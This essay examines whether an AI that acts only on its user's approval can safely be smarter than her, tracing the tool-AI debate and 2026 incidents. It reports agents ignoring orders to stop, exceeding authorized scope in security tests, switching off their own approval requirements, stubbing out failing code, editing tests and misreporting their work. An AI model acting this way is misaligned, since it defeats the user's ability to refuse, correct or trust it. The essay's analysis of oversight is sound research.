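# Can an AI with limited powers that acts only on its user's approval safely be smarter than its user?

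## The proposed system and the argument that it is safe

A user-confirming AI works out a plan for a goal its user has set, shows the user the plan and the consequences it predicts, and carries the plan out only after the user approves. People who worry about very capable AI have discussed such designs since at least 2011, usually as an alternative to a machine that decides and acts by itself. Many versions add bounded capability, meaning deliberate limits on how much money and computing power the system has, which domain it works in, what it can access, what it knows, or how hard it searches for a good plan.

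The proposal is appealing because checking a plan is often easier than making one. Someone who could never design a house can still see that a drawing has no stairs. If checking were always that much easier, a user could employ a far more intelligent system and refuse its bad ideas. The argument is less certain for plans whose faults only an equally capable planner would notice. The capability gap is how much better the system is than its user at a given kind of task, and the open question is how wide it can grow before the user's approval stops protecting anyone. The speed of improvement may matter too. If capability rises gradually, people have a chance to notice that approval is failing. They may have no such chance after a capability jump, a rise too large or too fast for people to notice its effects and respond before the next one.

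### One cycle, from request to result

Suppose a bakery owner asks the system to cut her electricity bill by a fifth. The system has her meter readings, the supplier's tariffs and the staff rota, and it can control the ovens and the cold room remotely. It generates candidate plans, predicts the consequences of each, and scores each prediction by how well it meets her request. It then shows her the plan with the best score, which is to switch to a tariff with cheap power at night, start baking at two in the morning, and let the cold room warm up to 12 degrees on weekday afternoons, when power costs most. Next to the steps, it lists the predicted consequences, including a saving of 24 per cent and new shifts for two bakers.

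She refuses because nobody will come in at two. She adds the condition that no shift can start before four, and the system searches again and finds a plan that would save 21 per cent. She approves it. The system then changes the tariff and reprograms the ovens and the cold room. When the next bill arrives, she can compare it with the forecast before she asks for anything else.

The plan still keeps the cold room too warm. When she read that line, she thought about the price of electricity and not about what the warmth would do to the custard. Her approval of the shifts was informed, because she understood their important consequences and would have refused a harmful version, as she in fact did. She approved the cold room setting without that understanding, but the system's log records both approvals in the same way.

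### Karnofsky's program

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out a similar design in 2011 while corresponding with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer. Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) starts from Karnofsky's observation that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after different actions, its makers can have it report the result instead of acting on it. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might have dangerous side effects. Over the next week Karnofsky made the idea more precise.

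He began with a two-line program that feeds data and a hypothetical action into a prediction function and prints the prediction. Two days later he compared the system he had in mind to Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive your car. You enter a destination, and the software returns a route and a map for inspecting it. If you dislike the route, you add a constraint and get another one.

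On 18 May he wrote the program out in full. Let A be the set of possible actions, D the available data, f the prediction function and U a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. The program first builds U from whatever the user typed. It then goes through the actions one at a time, predicts the outcome f(a, D) of each action a, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if it beats the best so far. At the end of the loop it has found

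a* = the action a in A with the highest value of U(f(a, D))

and it passes a* to a reporting function, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different dates and under different assumptions.

In this literature, "optimization" means the middle part, the search through possible plans for the one that scores highest on some measure. Karnofsky's two-line program doesn't optimize, because the user has to think of the action, while his longer program does nothing but optimize until it reports. The difference matters in the bakery because an owner who asks what would happen if she warmed the cold room has already begun to think about that room. If the search proposes warming it, she may not have thought about the room at all, and a plan that spoils custard loses no points because U contains no term for custard.

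Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He assumed a human-quality grasp of what the user wants, and he held D and A fixed, so that the program never goes out into the world to gather information. The search and the reporting function look harder than he allowed. No computer can loop through all possible actions, since even a plan made of a hundred yes-or-no choices has 2^100 versions, about 10^30. A real system has to search selectively, and the plan it finds will depend on the shortcuts in its search as well as on U. The reporting function, on which the user's protection entirely depends, has to make a plan that came out of a superhuman predictor clear to an ordinary reader.

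In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky called such a system "an enormously dangerous entity", since its owner could turn it to any purpose, good or bad. He worried more about someone using it to take over the world than about the software itself. His claim that it was safe assumed a user with good intentions who would let other people put checks on her. Such a user can still make mistakes, and the approval step is supposed to work despite them.

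### Oracle, genie and sovereign

Tallinn replied with a classification from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing. An oracle answers questions, and would tell the baker what a night tariff would save her. A genie carries out limited orders, and would cut the bill and stop. A sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own under an open-ended mandate, and would go on managing the bakery for years in whatever way it had calculated to be best.

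Tallinn wanted to know how firm these boundaries are. Add a main loop that takes the program's predictions and uses them to maximize some goal, he suggested, and the reporting system has become a genie or a sovereign with hardly any extra work. Karnofsky conceded the point with "Probably though not definitely". (Tallinn also asked what happens if the system can improve its own code, a question that belongs with sudden jumps in capability.)

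A user-confirming AI can act, but only with the user's consent. In the notation above, Karnofsky's system runs report(a*) and halts. An unsupervised agent runs execute(a*). The user-confirming system runs report(a*), waits, and runs execute(a*) only if the user approves. All three contain the same search and predictor, so any danger that comes from the search is present in all three.

### The 2012 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

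A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used the idea to criticize the Institute publicly. He understood its researchers to be aiming for an agent, by which he meant a system that acts to maximize some quantity, and hoping to give it values good enough that people could safely release it. Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the theory behind it. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and launching such an agent would mean relying entirely on an untested theory.

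Karnofsky called his alternative "tool AI", a system that reports the best plan it finds and leaves people to act on it. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including likely intermediate results and other options that scored well. Karnofsky concluded that, because the tool isn't instructed to bring the outcome about, there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. Much of the safety argument depends on this conclusion. The tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but a user with a readable report has some chance of catching that error.

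Karnofsky also answered the objection that a good planner must collect data, which is already a way of acting. He said the tool could propose data collection like any other plan. Once human review of such proposals had worked for a while, the developers could drop particular review steps, one domain at a time. So from early on, the supporters' case included loosening the safeguards gradually, provided that experience justified each change.

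Karnofsky cited the software of his day as evidence that planning can be separated from acting. Google Search and IBM's question-answering program Watson could display ranked answers without acting on them. It seemed to him that intelligence in general works this way, listing options and scoring them before doing anything, though he was "not highly confident" of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Institute, posted a response the same year. He thought the evidence was selective because people notice software that consults them and overlook software that doesn't, such as the systems that change a car's fuel mix without asking the driver or the trading programs that place orders in microseconds. His deeper objection was that "report to the user" sounds simple in English but is hard to write as a program. Someone has to specify how the system models the user's beliefs and how it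 chooses between explanations, and a system that chooses explanations for their effect on the user is close to manipulating the user. He added that some plans would be impossible for any human to check, even if the report were honest.

He wrote that he had thought a good deal about exactly what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. He did not conclude that approval is worthless. Still, both camps should be bothered that Karnofsky had offered no measure of how much protection approval gives, and that his most prepared critic did not have one either.

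### The conversation of October 2013

The two men resumed the argument on 27 October 2013, in a discussion of MIRI's strategy. The discussion also included Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) summarizes their disagreements. Steinhardt and Amodei found a question-answering oracle fairly plausible and expected that people could inspect its internal state without too much trouble. Yudkowsky thought such an oracle would be very hard to build, and said that the insides of AI programs tend to be opaque at first and become partly transparent only later.

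Nobody in the full transcript, which MIRI (2014) edited and partly paraphrased, says how much smarter than its user a system can be before the user's approval stops keeping it safe. The participants came closest when Yudkowsky said that the Google Maps design would not be all that safe if people followed its recommendations without really understanding them, and that people would do so. Steinhardt objected, jokingly, that he never follows Google Maps without understanding it, because "Its suggestions are so bad." His joke suggests that people check a tool's suggestions when their own judgment is better. As a tool improves until it is nearly always right, users lose that reason to check, while its plans become harder to follow.

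Amodei defended the design on different grounds, arguing that a user can always stop taking the advice. He said the dangerous case is a system that gives good advice many times and then one piece of catastrophic advice, and Yudkowsky agreed. If the plans "veered off gradually", Amodei said, it would not be nearly as dangerous. His defence therefore requires both that the user can refuse and that the plans go bad gradually rather than suddenly.

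By then Karnofsky had heard an objection that he called a good argument. The system tells you what it is going to do, but the account is too complicated for a person to understand, so you must either trust the system or "throw it out in the trash can". A helper that explains the plan would also have to be an intelligent agent, with its own risk of manipulation. Karnofsky still considered readable plans a real possibility. He denied ever having proposed a design to build, and said he had wanted the Institute to engage with a neglected option. Amodei said the "linchpin" of the whole dispute seemed to be how hard it is to achieve transparency, which means making an AI's workings readable to people.

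### Yudkowsky's "online genie"

The description that best fits the user-confirming AI comes from Yudkowsky, in a comment to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. *Task-directed AGI* is about general-purpose AI systems that follow a series of limited human orders and can query their user before and during the work. In the comment, Yudkowsky sketched a system that gets short-term objectives from humans and follows a general instruction to be conservative and avoid unnecessary impact. It describes its plans and their probable consequences so that humans can check them further, and then does what it described. The humans observe the results and file more requests.

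That is the bakery cycle with one addition, the standing instruction against side effects. According to the article on Arbital, limits suit such a system because each task needs only a bounded amount of effort. The system never needs to be as powerful as possible, and its makers can in principle limit its power to what the task requires. Yudkowsky, the leading critic of the tool idea, thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely. He therefore favoured a relative of the tool as a less ambitious first step, but the article says that building a task-directed system might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

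Christiano was less impressed, arguing that a genie that needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision will soon become impractical, especially if the humans need AI advice to make those decisions and the advising systems need human decisions in turn. He preferred to have the system predict what its user would say and consult the real user only occasionally. He also argued that human involvement helps only where humans can still do something the AI cannot, such as reason about other humans, and that there would be nothing like this left for humans to do if the AI were strictly superhuman.

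Yudkowsky accepted this for early genies and resisted it for later ones. A machine may be superhumanly good at answering well-specified questions and still not aim at what people want. The humans then supply the direction, whatever their ability. The disagreement matters because if approval works by adding human skill, it becomes less useful as the gap in ability between the AI and its user widens, and eventually adds nothing. Approval that works by adding human aims could still be useful when the gap is wide, but only if the user can still tell which plans serve those aims.

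### Approval in a present-day product

Developers now sell agents that ask before they act, though these are less complete than the proposed system. One example is Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral. According to *Safety and approvals*, part of its documentation, Work stops before any step that would create, modify, send, post or delete something in an outside system, such as an email or a calendar entry. The user can decline, approve that one action ("Continue"), or choose "Always allow", which lets the agent use the same function for the rest of the session without asking again. She can also watch the agent's reasoning and its list of steps as they appear.

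She does not get a plan to approve. Mistral says that the work starts immediately and that the steps appear as the agent works. There is a stop button, with a warning that an action that has already reached the outside system counts as done. In the bakery, she would get separate requests to change the tariff, edit the rota and adjust the cold room. Each request is easier to read than a whole plan, which is an advantage. But some dangers come from how the steps combine, and the screen has no fixed place for the predicted consequences, which were the main thing the user looked at in Karnofsky's version.

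### Five premises

The case for the user-confirming AI comes down to five premises.

- P1: the system keeps to the approved plan.
- P2: the user can recognise a disastrous plan.
- P3: limits contain a mistaken approval.
- P4: people keep the safeguards.
- P5: failures show early in correctable form.

If all five conditions hold, the user is safe even if the system is much smarter than she is. Each condition could fail as the capability gap grows, though not necessarily at the same point.

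The argument needs P1 because, if the system does anything of consequence that was not in the report, it no longer matters how carefully the baker read it. It needs P4 because the approval requirement may not last. She may tire of reading and press "Always allow", or a rival bakery may let its own system run unchecked and undercut her. Tallinn predicted in 2011 that competing groups would try to minimize the time their systems spend waiting for the next human interaction.

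P2 and P3 back each other up, which makes the argument stronger than critics of either premise alone tend to allow. A plan does harm only if the user misses the danger and the limits also fail to contain it, so neither safeguard has to stop every dangerous plan. Suppose the baker's cold room has a mechanical stop, set at 5 degrees, that no software can move. If she approves the warm afternoons, the stop keeps the room from getting warmer than 5 degrees. She loses part of her saving, but no customers are harmed.

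How much the two safeguards together reduce the risk depends on whether they fail on the same plans. Let m be the chance that the user approves a dangerous plan, and c the chance that the limits fail once she has approved it. The chance of harm from that plan is m × c. If m and c are both one in twenty, the chance of harm is one in 400, and harm becomes more likely than not after about 277 dangerous plans. But if the limits fail on exactly the plans she mistakenly approves, c is 1, the chance of harm is one in twenty, and 14 dangerous plans are enough to make harm more likely than not.

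The second case can easily arise, because people both choose the limits and read the plans. The mechanical stop works because an engineer had time, years earlier, to think about spoiled food. If a plan does damage in a way no one has ever considered, the engineer and the baker are both likely to miss it, and a wider capability gap probably means more such plans.

P5 is the premise that the first failure to get past both will be small and correctable, like one sour batch that the baker notices and traces to the cold room, so that she adds a rule about temperature before the next request. Karnofsky's faith in feedback loops and Amodei's hope that bad plans would go wrong gradually both depend on this premise. It is also the premise most vulnerable to a capability jump, since a system that has changed a great deal between one request and the next may cause a serious failure without causing a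 small one first.

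## What counts as smarter than the user, and what counts as disaster

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps was far more intelligent than he was at planning routes, and that many computers already surpassed people "in some relevant ways". Users don't need protection from a route planner, so whether a smarter system is dangerous depends on what it is better at. Four kinds of capability gap matter for a user-confirming AI, and one can be wide while another is narrow or missing.

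### Planning, checking, influence and volume

A planning gap exists when the system finds better plans than its user would. A checking gap exists when it is better than she is at finding faults in a plan. A shift timetable for twelve bakers with awkward holidays might take the bakery owner a weekend to work out, but she can check in five minutes that nobody has two shifts at once. Here the planning gap is wide and the checking gap is narrow, which is what supporters of approval hope for. The reverse is true of the plan to save power by letting the cold room get warmer. Anyone could think of it, but the owner has to know how fast bacteria grow in custard at 12 degrees to see what is wrong with it.

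An influence gap is wide when the system can predict and change what the user will do much better than she can notice and resist. In emails from 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether this ability would arrive together with the others. Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky's imagined system was safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or modelling people. Karnofsky replied that precise prediction of people may be impossible at any level of intelligence, since we can't predict exactly what an insect will do despite being much smarter. He may be right, but influence requires less precision. People can catch wasps with a jar of jam without predicting any particular wasp's path. Similarly, a system that has learned only that owners tend to approve plans that state the saving in the first line already has some influence over what they approve.

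A gap in speed or volume can open even if the user is better than the system at every task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this coarse measure misses many defects.

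Volume may not be the only reason for thin review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a human review rate of about 80 per cent for pull requests written without AI and below 30 per cent for people who run fleets of AI agents. But those people's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents came into use, so it seems some of them never cared much for review.

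### A chess engine and a persuasive adviser

Suppose an amateur plays a friendly game of chess and makes every move that an engine recommends. She could not have found the moves herself, and when the engine gives up a rook for an advantage fifteen moves later, she can't tell whether the sacrifice is sound. The planning and checking gaps are both enormous, and her approval is worthless as a check. She is still safe, because the worst that can happen is that she loses a friendly game.

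She is safe whether or not she understands the moves, because the engine can choose only among legal moves, and the worst of them loses a game. Its measure of a good move also covers everything that matters within the game, because the rules define winning exactly, whereas the bakery system's measure left out the custard. Finally, the engine picks moves for their effect on the board and has no model of the person it advises. If she bets her house on the game, she could lose it through a wrong move, even though the engine is no smarter.

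Suppose a system is worse at chemistry than a first-year student but very good at persuasion. It proposes that the baker keep her custard at 12 degrees and add a preservative it invented. A food chemist would reject the recipe within a minute. But the system has inferred from the baker's emails that she distrusts large suppliers and admires her grandmother's cooking, so it describes the mixture as an old household method that the industry abandoned for profit. This system might score below the baker on a general test of intelligence, yet it is much more dangerous to her than the engine is to the amateur. Calling the chemist would protect her, while limiting the system's skill at planning would not help much.

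### The user and her helpers

The chemist narrows the checking gap without making the baker any smarter. The gap that matters in practice is between the system and everything the user can use to check its plans, including experts, automatic tests and other AI systems.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and in May 2026 he had the AI model Claude translate it from one programming language into another. Claude's developer, Anthropic, owns Bun and employs him. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Claude took 11 days, and at its fastest it wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The result was more than a million lines long, so someone reading one line a second without sleep would have needed more than 11 days and could not have kept up.

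Sumner did not try to read it all. Bun already had tests that made a million separate checks of the program's behaviour, and they worked whatever language the program was in. For every copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others reviewed the changes, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner watched for problems, and when he found one he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. When he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, a basic check it must pass before it can run, Claude replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. He gave the reviewers a rule against such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within hours.

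According to Anthropic, the new version passed the whole test suite before it replaced the old one. Nineteen faults then appeared in things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them all. One engineer had supervised far more work than he could read, and the damage was small. But his situation was unusually favourable because he had a working original to compare the translation with, which a baker who asks for a new business plan does not have. The reviewers were copies of the AI that wrote the new version, so they probably shared some of its blind spots.

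Tests are also useful only if the system does not alter them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of programming tasks written by experts, with rules that a project's maintainers would insist on. About one run in ten lost credit for breaking those rules, and the strongest models lost the most. In some runs, the model edited the project's own tests to make them pass.

### Measuring the gap

Chess players measure differences in strength on the Elo scale, which gives each player a rating and turns the difference between two ratings into a forecast. If one player leads another by d points, then for the stronger player

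expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(-1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 1,000 points, 10^(-2.5) is about 0.003, and the expected score is about 0.997. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so in a game without draws a lead of 1,000 means odds of about 316 to 1.

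Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied this scale to the supervision of AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting something past it, such as a hidden fault in a program. They gave each model separate ratings as guard and opponent, because a model that hides faults well may not find them well. Approval is such a contest only if the system is, in effect, trying to get a bad plan accepted. The amateur may be 1,000 points weaker than her chess engine, but she isn't playing against it, so the 0.997 figure is irrelevant to her risk.

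Engels and colleagues also asked how skill at one task depends on general ability, which they approximated with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. Their model divides general ability into three ranges. Below a threshold g1, a player is too weak at the task for a little more general ability to help, like a toddler at chess. Between g1 and a higher threshold g2, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task. Above g2, the player is already as good as the task allows. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw.

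So a general lead of 400 points does not give a fixed advantage. In a game that needs the same skill from both sides, with both players between the thresholds, it becomes a lead of 200 points if α is 0.5, which gives an expected score of 0.76. If α is 2, it becomes a lead of 800 points, and the expected score is 0.99. If both players are above g2, the lead gives no advantage.

### Uneven abilities

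A single rating for general ability is even less informative when a system is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls this mix of strong performance and failures on particular inputs "jagged competence".

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 85 visual puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5, which topped most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved three puzzles, or 3.5 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine. Agents that could write their own image-processing code scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent. The test was small, and newer models may do much better, but a reader of the coding rankings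 would not have expected these results.

Models also did surprisingly poorly at office work. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the best model scored 36.6 per cent on 200 practical tasks from an office-skills exam, against a community reference score of 95.5 per cent, although the models had only one turn at each task. Two systems with the same average score can also have quite different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied overall on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks.

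An index that combines many benchmarks has the same weakness. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a warning from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes such an index, that narrow models may score low "despite being very capable within their domain". The persuasive adviser that knows no chemistry could easily score low for this reason.

The system's uneven abilities sometimes help the user, because it may make a mistake she can see at a glance, such as a floor plan with an oven blocking the fire exit. They can also give her false confidence. After a year of perfect bookkeeping, she will probably trust the system on food safety, although that is no evidence of its skill there. Anyone who claims that approval is safe up to a certain gap in ability therefore has to specify the task and who is helping her check.

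### Disaster and the routes to it

A disaster, in this argument, is harm that is both large and irreversible. A bad electricity tariff may cost the bakery a month's profit, but the owner can switch back. A spoiled batch of custard can't be recovered, but the loss is small. A customer's death from food poisoning is both large and irreversible. Most writers on the subject have had something much larger in mind. In his correspondence with Karnofsky, Tallinn put the chance that an AI disaster would kill us at ten per cent or more. He thought sudden rises in AI power were dangerous because nobody could correct or reverse them. P5, the premise that failures show early in correctable form, does not help with a first failure of this kind.

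Small approvals can also add up to a disaster. A bakery cold room that is too warm might make a few dozen people ill. But if ten thousand bakery owners approve the same advice, each looking only at her own plan, the result is a public health emergency that none of them approved.

Disaster can come about in four ways, and approval does not do the same work in each.

| Route to disaster | Example in the bakery | Gap that matters most | What approval can do |
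|---|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen side effect of an approved plan | The warm cold room poisons customers | Checking, or volume | Prevent it, if the owner sees the danger |
| Approval won by misleading the user | The report presents the preservative as a traditional remedy | Influence | Prevent it, if she sees through the report |
| A harmful plan the user wanted | The owner asks how to poison a rival's flour | Planning | Nothing |
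| Action without approval | The system resets the cold room before she answers | Speed, or skill at getting around controls | Nothing, unless something enforces the wait |

A system can cause harmful side effects without ill will. Tallinn's example was the many species that people have wiped out while doing something else. Similarly, a search that favours whatever users approve could produce a misleading report even if the system doesn't want to deceive.

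Karnofsky worried most about harmful plans that the user wanted. In the emails he and Tallinn published, he argued that such a system could give its owner a decisive lead. Someone with a one-day lead could ask it for superweapons, use them to take control of the world, and stop every rival project. The system would not have to act on its own or improve its own code. He even expected a greedy owner to prefer a system that only reported, because she would be afraid to let a more independent one loose. "The first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins," he wrote. Tallinn agreed that misuse was a danger, but pointed out that such a person might also destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous request.

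Confirmation offers no protection when the user who must confirm the plan wants the harm it would cause. Better reports make matters worse, because they help her find and fix the weak points in her plan. P2 can be entirely true of her, since she can recognise that the plan is disastrous for other people and still approve it. Of the five premises, only P3 could still help against such a user, and only if somebody else sets the limits and she cannot remove them.

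## Whether the system keeps to the approved plan

Approval protects a well-meaning user only if her answer decides what the system does next. P1, the premise that the system keeps to the approved plan, therefore contains three requirements. The system has to ask her before it takes any unapproved step that has important consequences. It has to follow the plan it showed her. And it has to accept refusal, whether she turns a plan down or changes her mind halfway through.

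Approval would be easy to enforce in Karnofsky's 2011 program, which reports its best action and halts, because a programmer could add a line that waits for a yes before anything runs. Present-day agents instead get their decisions from a language model, which acquired its behaviour in training. The user's request to confirm first is one sentence in the text that the model processes before it produces the next step. That sentence makes waiting more likely, but if the model issues a command anyway, the command runs unless a developer has built a separate mechanism to block it.

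### Failures without a hostile aim

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out the instruction to ask before acting, the agent continues the task without that restriction.

An agent can also remember the rule but misjudge when it applies. Suppose the bakery owner has approved a warmer afternoon setting for the cold room, which has an alarm that rings above 8 degrees. The system switches the alarm off because it would ring every weekday, and treats this as part of the setting she approved, though she would have wanted to know. But every plan leaves out many small steps, and no user wants to read about all of them, so the system needs some sense of which ones matter to her.

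OpenAI's advice to developers leaves much of that judgment to the model. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company suggests telling the model, which it released in November 2026, to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, and to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. That is sensible, since people who are asked about every step soon approve without reading. But the model still has to work out which actions are reversible. If it turns up the temperature in a cold room for an afternoon, the owner can quickly turn it back down, but she can't save the custard that was stored there.

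The system may also depart from the plan because circumstances change after she approves it. For example, the supplier might withdraw the night tariff, and the system might sign her up for the nearest alternative, which ties her in for three years. Or the plan may rest on a false belief from the start. Anthropic reviewed four incidents from security tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. Steps that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real organisations. Even if a person had approved those steps and Claude had followed them exactly, the result would have been quite different from what that person thought they were approving.

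Her refusal can also fail without the agent resisting her, which leaves her no better off than if it had. An agent searching for the highest-scoring plan treats her refusal as one more condition and applies it literally. If she rules out shifts before four, the next plan might put two bakers "on call" from three. Her refusal might also arrive too late. If she types "stop" while the agent is working through two hundred operations, the software might not deliver her message until the batch ends.

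### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer. For weeks she had let it sort a small practice inbox. Then she gave it her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent then deleted emails, according to her posts, which are quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Fortune (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026) also covered the case.

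The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes her screenshots, which include the agent's proposal to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. She told it not to, but it carried on, even after further orders to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes.

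Yue explained that her real inbox was so much larger than the practice one that the agent's software had to summarize its earlier text, a process called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. This accounts well for the agent's failure to ask, but not for its failure to stop. She sent the orders to stop while the deletion was under way, so they should have been among the most recent text the model had. Perhaps the software delivered them late, or the model gave them too little weight against the unfinished task.

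Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had restated the rule and the model could have agreed with her whatever had happened earlier. In general, an agent's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence about causes, since it is more text from the same model.

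Of the 2026 cases in this section, this one comes closest to a user-confirming AI. A real user had asked to see the plan first, was available to approve it, and plainly refused once she saw what was happening. The agent neither asked for her approval nor accepted her refusal. The case is much weaker evidence about systems with a built-in approval step, because OpenClaw didn't have one that applied here. ITC.ua's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент OpenClaw, несмотря на запрет, массово удалил письма директора Meta* reports that critics on social media also pointed out that the agent can act without human confirmation. The agent responded by writing a rule into its memory file that requires a plan and explicit approval before any bulk operation. That should make the rule harder to lose, but it is still a written instruction that the model may or may not follow.

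### Agents that exceeded their authorized scope

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in internal tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

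The same model had become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for stopping before a difficult task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Waiting for permission is itself an obstacle to finishing a task, so a developer who trains for persistence may unintentionally make the model less likely to ask. Jain's published comments don't establish whether a person was approving steps in these tests, or what the model would have done after a clear no. They do show that a newer and more capable model can be worse at asking than the one before it. The developer noticed this before release, as supporters of gradual testing would hope.

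The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the same day on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations of a security test, the model attacked software that other programs depended on and that was outside the test's authorized scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then gave more explicit instructions that restricted the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

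Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because these figures count completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. But AISI found that Astra also had a higher rate of unsanctioned activity overall, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. AISI ran the test with the filters that normally block attacks switched off, and said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

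No person was approving steps. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked, yet they attacked less often than Astra. Asking gave little protection because Astra also decided whether the reply counted as approval. A user-confirming AI would ask someone who could refuse. This experiment could not measure how often Astra would have accepted a refusal, since nobody refused.

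OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI had run both models in a simulation of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts of more serious misbehaviour as 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, or about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

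These results are compatible with AISI's, because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anything, whereas in a security test its job is to attack and the only restriction is the boundary it must respect. Even at the lower rate, a company that gave Astra a thousand such tasks a day would expect about four serious flags a week. In one flagged case, Astra enabled every available action, turned off the approval requirement for each one, and then scheduled an automation. If an agent can change that setting, a user may still expect it to ask her when it no longer has to.

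On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some of the evidence comes from outside simulations. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own evaluations took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by Simon Willison, counts 19 instances across 122 runs of two security challenges, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. They occurred in ten of the runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. It is unsure how far the model recognised that real people were involved. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately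 given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The agents acted autonomously, so this incident too shows what happens when the system alone decides whether a step is within bounds, not how it responds when a person says no.

### Stated reasoning and actual behaviour

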